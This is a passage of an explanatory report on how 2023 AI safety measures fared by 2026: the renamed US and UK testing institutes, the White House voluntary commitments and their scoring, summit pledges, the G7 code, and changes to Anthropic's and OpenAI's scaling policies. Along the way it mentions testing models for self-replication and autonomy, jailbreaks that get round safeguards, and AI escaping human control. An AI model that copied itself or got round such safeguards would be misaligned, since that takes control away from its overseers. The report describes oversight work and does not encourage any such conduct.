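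A count of evaluations doesn't show how thorough each one was, or whether a developer changed anything as a result. It is also unclear whether the companies that signed in 2024 still give the same access. NIST disclosed that the centre had renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. Desmarais points out in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* that the centre did not explain what had changed. OpenAI, at least, was still taking part. Its head of global affairs said the company had given the government GPT-5.5 before releasing it that spring.

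All of these agreements are voluntary, as the first two were, so a developer could stop answering the centre's questions. The testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 also relies on developers' consent. Even so, the centre had better access to models in May 2026 than it ever had as the "AI Safety Institute".

### Fewer published results and no permanent director

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, who was in charge when the May agreements were signed, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. Stanciuc (2026) called the renaming "more than cosmetic" in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

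In June, between the agreements and Fall's resignation, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes the claim to an American newspaper that had spoken to several people familiar with the matter. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

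The Associated Press went further in November. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its reporter wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too strong. The centre has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the work must have come out after the reported halt. In the autumn, NIST announced the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI. Later in November came a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that a person gets from an AI system compared with what they could do without it, for example in making a weapon. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.)

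The centre appears to have stopped publishing only its findings about the leading American models. It still publishes methods, as well as findings about Chinese systems. The exact terms of the halt are not public, so this is an inference from what the centre published afterwards, but it would explain why journalists described the centre as silent in the same month that it issued new guidance.

The 2024 reports show that testers can publish a summary of such findings without explaining how to carry out an attack. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed account of which cyberattacks a model can carry out is useful to attackers, and a company may hand over a model more readily if the results stay private. But without a summary, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre found nothing or found something serious that officials ignored. The companies and the White House get the results,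 while Congress, which pays for the tests, has had to ask for them.

The centre's independence has weakened too. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told the site that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier, around April, to help manage the centre. The first of the centre's two directors started and left in April. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

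Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. All of these views are plausible. None of the accounts includes a case of someone altering a test result, but the halt on publication removes the easiest way for outsiders to notice one. Secrecy and direct White House management are each defensible for a small national security office, but together they leave very little outside check on it.

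The promised money had not arrived by November. The centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, as in 2024, although it now had agreements with five developers instead of two and far more capable models to examine. OpenAI, whose products the centre inspects, had asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. The Associated Press describes the centre as "tiny" and reports that staff have left, but neither the AP nor NIST gives a headcount.

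### "Super intelligence" and the consortium

The third name came from an order Trump signed. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that the order told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST applied the new term widely, and its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

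The second renaming hardly changed the centre's duties. The 2025 mandate, as the innovation-policy group SSTI and ETCentric reproduced it, matches the one in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, except for "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits about which parts of NIST help with standards. But the centre changed in other ways through 2026, with a halt on reports, the loss of two directors and a move towards the White House.

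The consortium attached to the old institute is a milder case. Since January 2024 it had brought outside organisations together to work on measuring and testing AI. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a new focus on "innovation and adoption", and invited new members. NIST wrote in its FAQ that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". This implies that the consortium had done little for some time, which is a bigger loss than dropping "safety" from its name.

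The new plan keeps more of the old subject matter than its slogan suggests. FedScoop lists six task groups, including one on risks and impacts, one on chemical and biological security, and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The inclusion of bias is surprising because the administration had removed checks for discrimination from its rules on government AI a year earlier. The groups may not produce anything, since a consortium of volunteers can exist for years with little more than a list of topics.

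### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and each change came with a larger role. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, its fourth name in under two years.

Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which was mostly true. It kept its research on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, and it added a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how criminals use AI to commit fraud and make images of child abuse. But it dropped bias as a subject, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

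Dropping bias did narrow the institute's work. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring program can no longer expect the institute to study such programs at some point, as they might have in 2023. Other regulators still enforce equality and data protection law, but they do not have early access to the most advanced models, so they would find it harder to spot a new form of bias in a system before millions of people were using it.

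After its name changed from "safety" to "security", the institute continued to address the more speculative worry that AI systems could escape human control. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their makers intend.

The British institute has far more resources than the American centre. The Associated Press puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the institute. By 2025 the institute employed more than a hundred technical staff. In December 2025 it published a report on trends in frontier AI, based on its tests of more than 30 models since 2023.

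The two national bodies still work together. In 2026, NIST reported a joint exercise by the AI Security Institute and the American centre, both of which had been renamed since they ran tests together in 2024.

Britain's institute, like the American centre, has no statute protecting it. Ministers said in late 2024 that they intended to make it an independent body by law, but by the end of 2025 they had not introduced the bill. It has survived so far because two governments of different parties both wanted it. That is decent evidence of support, but a future government that didn't want it could close it.

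### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network had ten founding members (nine countries and the EU) and first met in San Francisco that November. It grew out of the cooperation on testing that governments had agreed to at Bletchley in 2023.

The network still exists. By June 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes" from its name, and had published a list of key practices and open questions on measuring AI under the new name. The new name is arguably more accurate, because not all the members had a body called a safety institute and measurement is what they have in common. It also suits an American administration that dislikes the word "safety", and may be one of the concessions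 made to keep the United States in the group.

Agreeing on how to measure AI is useful because testers in Tokyo and London can't compare their results if they run the same test differently, and a developer can then quote whichever result is more flattering. But members that agree on methods still don't have to test any particular model or tell the others what they find. The halt on American reports could therefore weaken the network even if no member leaves.

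### Whether the purpose changed

Some commentators thought only the label had changed and others thought the purpose had, partly because they were judging different years. FedScoop and MacKenzie wrote in June 2025, when the American centre still had its institutional home, its agreements and most of its tasks. Stanciuc wrote in July 2026, after the reported halt on publishing and the departure of two directors.

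The label view is close to right for Britain on both audit dates. The institute counts as "renamed" because it dropped one subject and added another but still does largely what the Sunak government founded it to do. A model submitted for testing in January 2025 would have undergone much the same tests for dangerous capabilities as one submitted a year later.

At the end of 2025, the American centre counted as "renamed", because its statement of purpose had changed but its main function, testing, had not. Its new duty to resist foreign regulation was a real change of purpose, but it was in addition to the testing. By early December 2026, the testing had expanded and the centre's public role had shrunk. In late 2024, a test of a leading American model could end in a public report. The same test now apparently ends in a briefing for the company and the government. "Diluted" is the fairer word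 for this change in reporting, though the institute had published its reports by choice. No law or order had required publication, so the administration could end it without revoking anything.

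## Left unimplemented: what companies promised the White House

When OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American institute test their models, they were partly keeping a promise they had made to the White House a year earlier to work towards sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities with governments. It was one of eight promises in the White House's three-page *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

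Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients brought eight more together on 12 September to announce theirs, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Elon Musk's xAI is not among them.

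### Eight promises of uneven precision

The eight promises range from ones anyone can check on a website to ones nobody could check. The last column shows the 16 companies' average scores, which Wang and colleagues based on evidence up to the end of 2024.

| Promise | What it involved | How easy it is to check | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and bias | The topics are specific, the amount of testing is not | 35% |
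| Sharing information | Joining a forum, and telling companies and governments about dangerous capabilities | Membership is public, but most of the sharing is private | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | Secure storage, limited staff access, detection of insider threats | Specific, but mostly secret | 17% |
| Outside reports of flaws | Bug bounties, contests or prizes | Public, but the companies choose which flaws count | 34% |
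| Marking AI content | Watermarks or origin data for AI-made audio and images, and tools to detect them | Outsiders can test it | 92% |
| Public reporting | A report on every significant new model | Easy | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | "Empowering" safety teams, advancing privacy, protecting children | Hard, because almost anything counts | 55% |
| AI for society's problems | Work on climate, cancer and cyber defence, and public education | Hard, for the same reason | 35% |

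The scope of the promises is also unclear. Those that mention particular models cover only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, most leading models released since 2024 are covered. If the frontier moves with every release, a new model that only equals the best rival is exempt, and a company that is always slightly behind is never bound by these promises. For the September group, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. The change was sensible, because a company like Adobe or IBM might never have built a model that beat GPT-4.

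### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the original document. Scoring 16 companies required 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision independently, giving a source and a quotation every time. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and all four authors settled the rest by discussion.

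A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks and news reports didn't count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic. The paper came out in October 2025, but all the scores describe the companies before Trump returned to office.

OpenAI's score for protecting model weights shows how this worked. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. This promise has three indicators:

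- *Secure storage*: the company must describe security controls specifically for its weights, because general good practice in cybersecurity isn't enough. OpenAI had described secure research environments built partly to protect weights, so it got the point.
- *Detection of insider threats*: the company must have a programme for spotting employees who might steal or leak its models. The researchers found no evidence of one at OpenAI, so it got nothing.
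- *Limited access*: only staff who need the weights for their work should be able to reach them. OpenAI had described an internal tool, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. It got the point.

Anthropic also scored two points out of three, or 67 percent, but not for the same two criteria. Its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme, but what it said about access controls was not specific to model weights. Microsoft also scored 67 percent, while Amazon and Google got one point each. The other eleven companies got zero, so the average was 17 percent.

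One of the eleven was Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models and may have no frontier weights to protect. For this reason, Palantir gets full marks by default in the paper's detailed tables, which raises the average to 23 percent. That is still poor, and the average without Palantir is 18 percent.

Across all 30 indicators, the companies averaged 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points, or 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The order just below OpenAI is less certain, because the paper's text puts Anthropic and Microsoft level with it, but the table of individual points gives them 80 and 73 percent. The companies that signed in July averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged about 43 percent.

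The 92 percent for marking AI content is inflated because companies whose flagship models didn't produce audio or images, such as Anthropic, automatically got full marks. The seven companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent, the best result for any of the eight promises. Many of them used a common industry standard for recording where a file came from, and having a shared standard probably makes this kind of promise easier to keep.

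No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had started a $2 million fund for AI literacy, but the researchers ruled that it covered what AI can do and not its limits or effects, a ruling that seems strict. They were more generous on protecting children, giving Meta the point for working with two child-safety organisations even though encryption on its platform makes abuse harder to detect. Other scorers could reasonably have reversed both decisions.

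### Secret compliance

A company that protects its weights well has good reasons not to publish the details. The companies promised to protect their weights, and only the promise on public reporting required them to publish anything. A zero from Wang and colleagues therefore means only that outsiders couldn't confirm the work, and the researchers acknowledge that the company may still have done some.

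For example, the only reference beside OpenAI's missing point is a 2024 news article about the company hiring somebody to investigate its own employees. The hire suggests OpenAI was building an insider threat programme, but a news article was not enough to earn the point. Anthropic may have lost a point in a similar way. By August 2025 its transparency page described access checks for each user of its models, which might satisfy a scorer today.

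Secrecy doesn't explain everything, though. For each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published evidence that met it, so companies can disclose something useful without helping a thief. Confirming that an insider threat programme exists, for example, reveals very little.

Relying on companies' own documents can also inflate their scores. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work. He said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. But Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bug bounties and recorded that the programme covered model issues. They relied on OpenAI's 2023 announcement, so a later change of policy doesn't explain the difference. If Stein-Perlman was right, OpenAI would lose two points,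 bringing its total down to 77 percent.

Public reporting is the fairest test because the companies promised to publish this information. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that covered severe dangers such as biological weapons. Some of the others could argue that their models were never powerful enough to fall under the commitment. Even so, secrecy is a much less plausible explanation for this gap than for the one on model weights.

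### Promises to do what companies already did

Even a perfect score would not show that the White House had changed anything. The researchers searched for whatever each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first companies signed, so OpenAI could get credit for a bug bounty it had launched that April. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories did better because the promises already suited the way they worked, and they recommend that companies report after six months on what they have changed.

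The promises may still have had some effect. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, in the same month that they promised to create or join such a forum. They may well have been planning it already, but a public promise with the president gave them a reason to finish. A promise can also make an existing practice more awkward to drop later. If a company promised the White House that it would red-team its models and then quietly stopped, a journalist could ask why.

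The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises, and asked for no progress reports. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that even where companies said they had red-teamed their models thoroughly, outsiders didn't know exactly what the companies had tested for or what the results were.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made a much more precise promise on 5 July 2023, sixteen days before the White House announcement. It said it was setting up a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the work four years and pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then. This promise was separate from the eight made to the White House, and was one of the few that summer to include a number.

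The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it had never come close to getting 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

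Even this promise was less exact than it looked. The 20 percent applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies have bought far more since. If OpenAI's total had grown tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would have been only 2 percent of it. OpenAI had also not said how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so it could have given the team very little at first and still claimed to be on schedule.

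That excuse became hard to defend once the team was gone. OpenAI could still argue that safety research elsewhere in the company should count towards the 20 percent, but it would have to publish figures for anyone to believe it. On the available evidence, OpenAI broke the promise. Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI the highest score in their study. They awarded it the point for advancing safety research because of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. That point required only some safety research, so a high score does not guarantee that a company kept a specific promise like this one.

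### After the Biden administration left

The companies intended the eight promises to last until similar regulations arrived, regardless of who was president. Trump's return to office therefore ended none of them, and he could not revoke them because they were the companies' own promises. But "intend" is a weak word, and a company that changed its mind could cite that wording.

In 2023 most people treated the promises as a stopgap. The White House called them a first step towards binding obligations, and so did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected them to provide some accountability while binding rules were slowly being developed. But Congress passed no such rules while Biden was in office,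 and the reporting duty in his executive order ended with the order. The companies had promised to do certain things until a regulator took over, and in January 2025 no federal regulator was about to do so.

The change of president in January 2025 mostly removed pressure on the companies to keep their promises to the White House. Biden's White House had said it would keep reminding them of their responsibilities, and calls from a president's staff can be persuasive. His successor, Donald Trump, had campaigned against Biden's AI policy.

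State law then made it harder to tell when the promises expire. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic wrote one in December 2025 partly to comply with it. The 2023 document does not specify whose regulations count or whether each promise can expire separately. A company could argue that SB 53 has replaced its promise on public reporting. The promise to use AI against climate change and cancer might never expire, since no regulator is likely to require it.

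Among the companies, Anthropic most clearly changed its public references to the commitments. In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that the 2023 commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's transparency page, though a later White House pledge on sexual abuse images was still there. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's reply that this wasn't "a change in substance", that the company was working on a fix, and that it still followed the commitments.

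Anthropic restored the White House commitments to its page on 28 August 2025, listing them fourth among its eight sets of voluntary promises. Throughout the page, Anthropic noted which promises each of its practices helped to fulfil, but it never named the 2023 White House ones. It mostly cited the G7 code and the promises that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which cover many of the same topics. The July 2026 version follows the same pattern. The page describes much of Anthropic's safety work, but not how the company thinks it is meeting each of the eight White House promises.

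Evidence about the other signatories is sparser. By the end of 2024, Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce had also published something about how they were meeting the commitments. People of Color in Tech reports that multiple companies, which it does not name, confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed. It adds that several had removed language about diversity from their websites, but that doesn't show that any of them gave up on testing or security.

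### Broken, too vague to break, or dropped

A promise can be broken only if it is definite enough for an outsider to show that the company didn't keep it. Apart from OpenAI's 20 percent, the best candidate for a broken promise is testing for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. The signatories promised to give this "significant attention". A year later, according to Transformer, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. That test is relevant, but it isn't the one Meta promised. Wang and colleagues later found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published testing that covered every danger on the list.

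Many of the other promises are too vague to break. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought these programmes arguably still complied, because the document didn't specify which flaws a bounty had to cover. The promises were also vague about testing. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If so, the testing was poor, but OpenAI had not promised to spend any particular amount of time on it.

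A company quietly drops a promise when it stops keeping it without announcing the change. For a few days, Anthropic seemed to have done this when it deleted a promise from its website, but it said publicly that the promise still stood and later put it back. Whether a web page has been deleted is poor evidence of whether a promise has been dropped, since a company can leave a promise online for years after the staff who worked on it have gone. The best sign of that would be a practice disappearing from the company's reports.

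"Left unimplemented" fairly describes some of the promises at some of the companies, but it is too harsh for all eight promises together. The companies did much of what they promised on marking content, and the larger ones did a fair amount of testing and reporting. There is too little public evidence to judge how well they kept their promise to protect model weights.

The scores are also two years old, and some would now be different. In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. Google and Microsoft would probably earn it now, because they signed testing agreements with the American centre in May 2026. The point for joining a forum on safety standards looks weaker than it did. All 16 companies got it for belonging to the US institute's consortium, which seems to have done little for some time before its 2026 relaunch. The six members of the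 Frontier Model Forum could cite that membership instead, but the other ten might struggle to show that they had belonged to a working forum.

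## Diluted: summit pledges and companies' own safety policies

Governments and companies rewrote some of the 2023 measures instead of ending or ignoring them. The summit Britain held at Bletchley Park led to a series with a different agenda, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised the safety policies they published in late 2023. Governments and companies can weaken a measure because they lost interest in it or because they found that part of it didn't work.

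A pledge or policy has plainly been diluted if the later text requires less than the earlier one in the same circumstances, and whoever changed it gave no reason based on evidence, such as test results or experience of putting it into practice. If they did give such a reason, the change is closer to learning, even though the text requires less.

Anthropic, for example, relaxed its testing schedule. Its 2023 policy required it to check its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and in October 2024 it changed this to every six. The company had found that the shorter deadline pushed its teams to test often rather than well. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving them. A longer interval suits the company, so some suspicion is reasonable, but its explanation comes from a year of running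 the tests.

Neither question settles whether a change was wise. A company can have a sensible strategic reason for dropping a promise even if it has learned nothing new about the danger.

### The summits after Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the EU accepted in a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. The summit also produced an understanding on testing and commissioned a scientific report.

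At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, did not sign this statement. Safety was still a main subject, although the hosts had added innovation and inclusion to the agenda.

The bigger change came in Paris in February 2025. France's AI Action Summit ended with announcements of more than 100 billion in AI investment. Kraus recalls that US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. Vance also warned against regulation that would strangle the technology. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the statement did not adequately address global governance and national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that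 it had lost interest in AI's dangers.

India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its voluntary declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. That was about three times as many signatories as at Bletchley, but this declaration was easier to sign because it committed them to little. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

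None of these declarations was binding, so the fair comparison is between what governments were willing to put on the agenda. By that measure, governments were asked to do less about severe risks at the later summits. Kraus attributes the shift to Trump's return, competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing commercial success of AI. Trump can't be the whole explanation, since France began planning its summit well before his election. Most of these causes are political pressures rather than evidence about the risks. Commercial success comes closest to evidence, because people learn something about a technology by using it for two years without a disaster. But what they learned applies to the models they used, and the Bletchley declaration was largely about future models.

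### The scientific report

The report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley fared much better than the summits' agenda. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, just before Paris, and the second in February 2026, just before New Delhi. Politicians became less and less inclined to discuss it at the summits, and the United States did not back the second edition, but the work continued.

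By the definitions used here, the report survived. It still summarises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, as governments asked in 2023. This is also the easiest kind of measure to maintain, because it is cheap and needs a chair and a small staff rather than agreement between governments. It recommends no policies, so governments can welcome it without acting on it. Kraus mentions other work of this type under way in 2025, such as a Singapore document on research priorities and a planned United Nations scientific panel, but regards these as exceptions to the general retreat.

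The understanding on testing also did better than the declaration, since the American and British institutes still test models under their new names.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which were more demanding than anything signed at Bletchley. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, neither of which had made the White House commitments.

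Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. That is a mediocre result for a promise that only required each company to publish a document. But no leading developer had such a policy in the summer of 2023, so the summits probably helped turn an experiment by two or three companies into a common practice.

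The promise to stop is harder to assess, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. No outsider can penalise a company for getting either wrong. The promise also contains no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added something like that exception to their own policies, and it is unclear how those policies fit with the promise.

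### The G7 code of conduct

By contrast, the text of the G7's October 2023 code hasn't changed. In this voluntary code, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to test for dangers such as biological threats and self-replicating models, invest in cybersecurity and respect intellectual property.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme based on the code. Companies answer a long questionnaire on how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers so that anyone can compare them. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, pledged to take part at the launch, and 20 organisations reported in the first round. That is a small number for a scheme open to every AI developer in the world, but it includes several of the most important companies. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House commitments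 for having no monitoring at all, whereas the code now at least has public self-reporting.

Kraus points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7 leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity, from their June 2025 summit in Alberta. A month later, the American AI Action Plan criticized vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas". The code still exists and has gained a reporting scheme, but it has lost most of its political support. If it disappears, it will most likely be because fewer companies report each year.

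### How Anthropic's promise to pause worked

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dealt with catastrophes, meaning harm that an AI model directly causes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example in a biological attack, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing it.

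Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an answer to the British government, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Under its policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set warning thresholds low enough that effective compute would have to grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous. Because that gap was larger than the interval between tests, a model shouldn't be able to become dangerous without first triggering a warning.

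If a test raised an alarm, Anthropic could continue training only if the next level's security was already in place. Otherwise, it had to stop while staff checked whether the alarm was false. If it was, Anthropic had to write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the alarm was real, it had to wait until the security was ready. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

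A footnote in the policy also covered rivals. Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines, so a model could move down a level if defences improved. But it would not count other companies' AI models in that baseline. A rival releasing something catastrophic would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its rules after consulting governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

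### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three times before the end of 2025. The changelog in the July 2026 edition gives a reason for most of the changes, and the reasons vary in quality.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin. Its review had found that the tests in one area weren't designed to establish such a margin, and that nobody could yet predict it with confidence. The company had learned that it had promised something it didn't know how to do. In the same revision it stopped treating early signs of autonomy as an automatic trigger for level 3 safeguards. A model that reached that point would instead get more tests while the company hurried to prepare stronger protection. Anthropic now believed, more as a judgement than a finding, that such abilities, at the level it had first chosen, did not need level 3 safeguards.

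In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. This is plausible, but the old promise had forced the company to think about the next danger before it was under pressure to release something. A general commitment to review the list of dangers does this less well.

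The change of 14 May 2025 looks worse. Level 3 security had covered most employees who might steal a model, explicitly excluding only very sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that someone wanting help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick the public model than to get a stolen copy, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to the level 3 standard. Anthropic's argument may be right, but the company cited no new evidence, and relaxing the rule about a week before first applying it gives people reason to doubt its motives.

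None of this changed the central promise. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards. On 31 December 2025, the first audit date, less central parts of the policy had been diluted, but its promise to pause was intact.

### The rewrite of February 2026

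Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general form of that promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update so far. The table compares the old terms, the new terms and those of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is discussed below.

| | First version, 2023 | Revised version |
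|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: when to stop | Whenever the model's abilities outrun the safeguards for its level | For a "highly capable" model, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of all rivals, or if all rivals at that level have strong safeguards and it does not |
| Anthropic: if a rival goes ahead | A rival's dangerous model is no excuse; exception for an extreme emergency | No duty to stop; it must explain its decision if it relies on the risk that others already pose |
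| OpenAI: when to stop | No release if risk stays above "medium" after safeguards; no further development if it stays above "high" | No release at "high" capability without sufficient safeguards; at "critical", safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI: if a rival goes ahead | No exception | It may lower its own requirements, under stated conditions |

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, which is one of the July 2026 tests for "highly capable". Two rivals will have similar models within a month, and one of them has poor safeguards. The first condition for a delay fails because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second fails because not every rival is careful. Anthropic could still choose to wait, but its policy would not require it to. Under the 2023 rules, it would have had to stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

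The duty to stop no longer applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation.

Other parts of the policy are still unconditional. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing level 3 protections against its models helping people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. The rewrite also added duties. The company must publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, including its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. If it relies on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and get the report approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors. In some cases an independent reviewer must also see the report with almost nothing blacked out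 and publish an opinion on it.

So the new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more but restrains it less. Anthropic has already reduced some of that disclosure, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. In February, the policy required the company to show the full risk reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Since July, the company has had to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with a few redactions.

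### Anthropic's reason, and the replies

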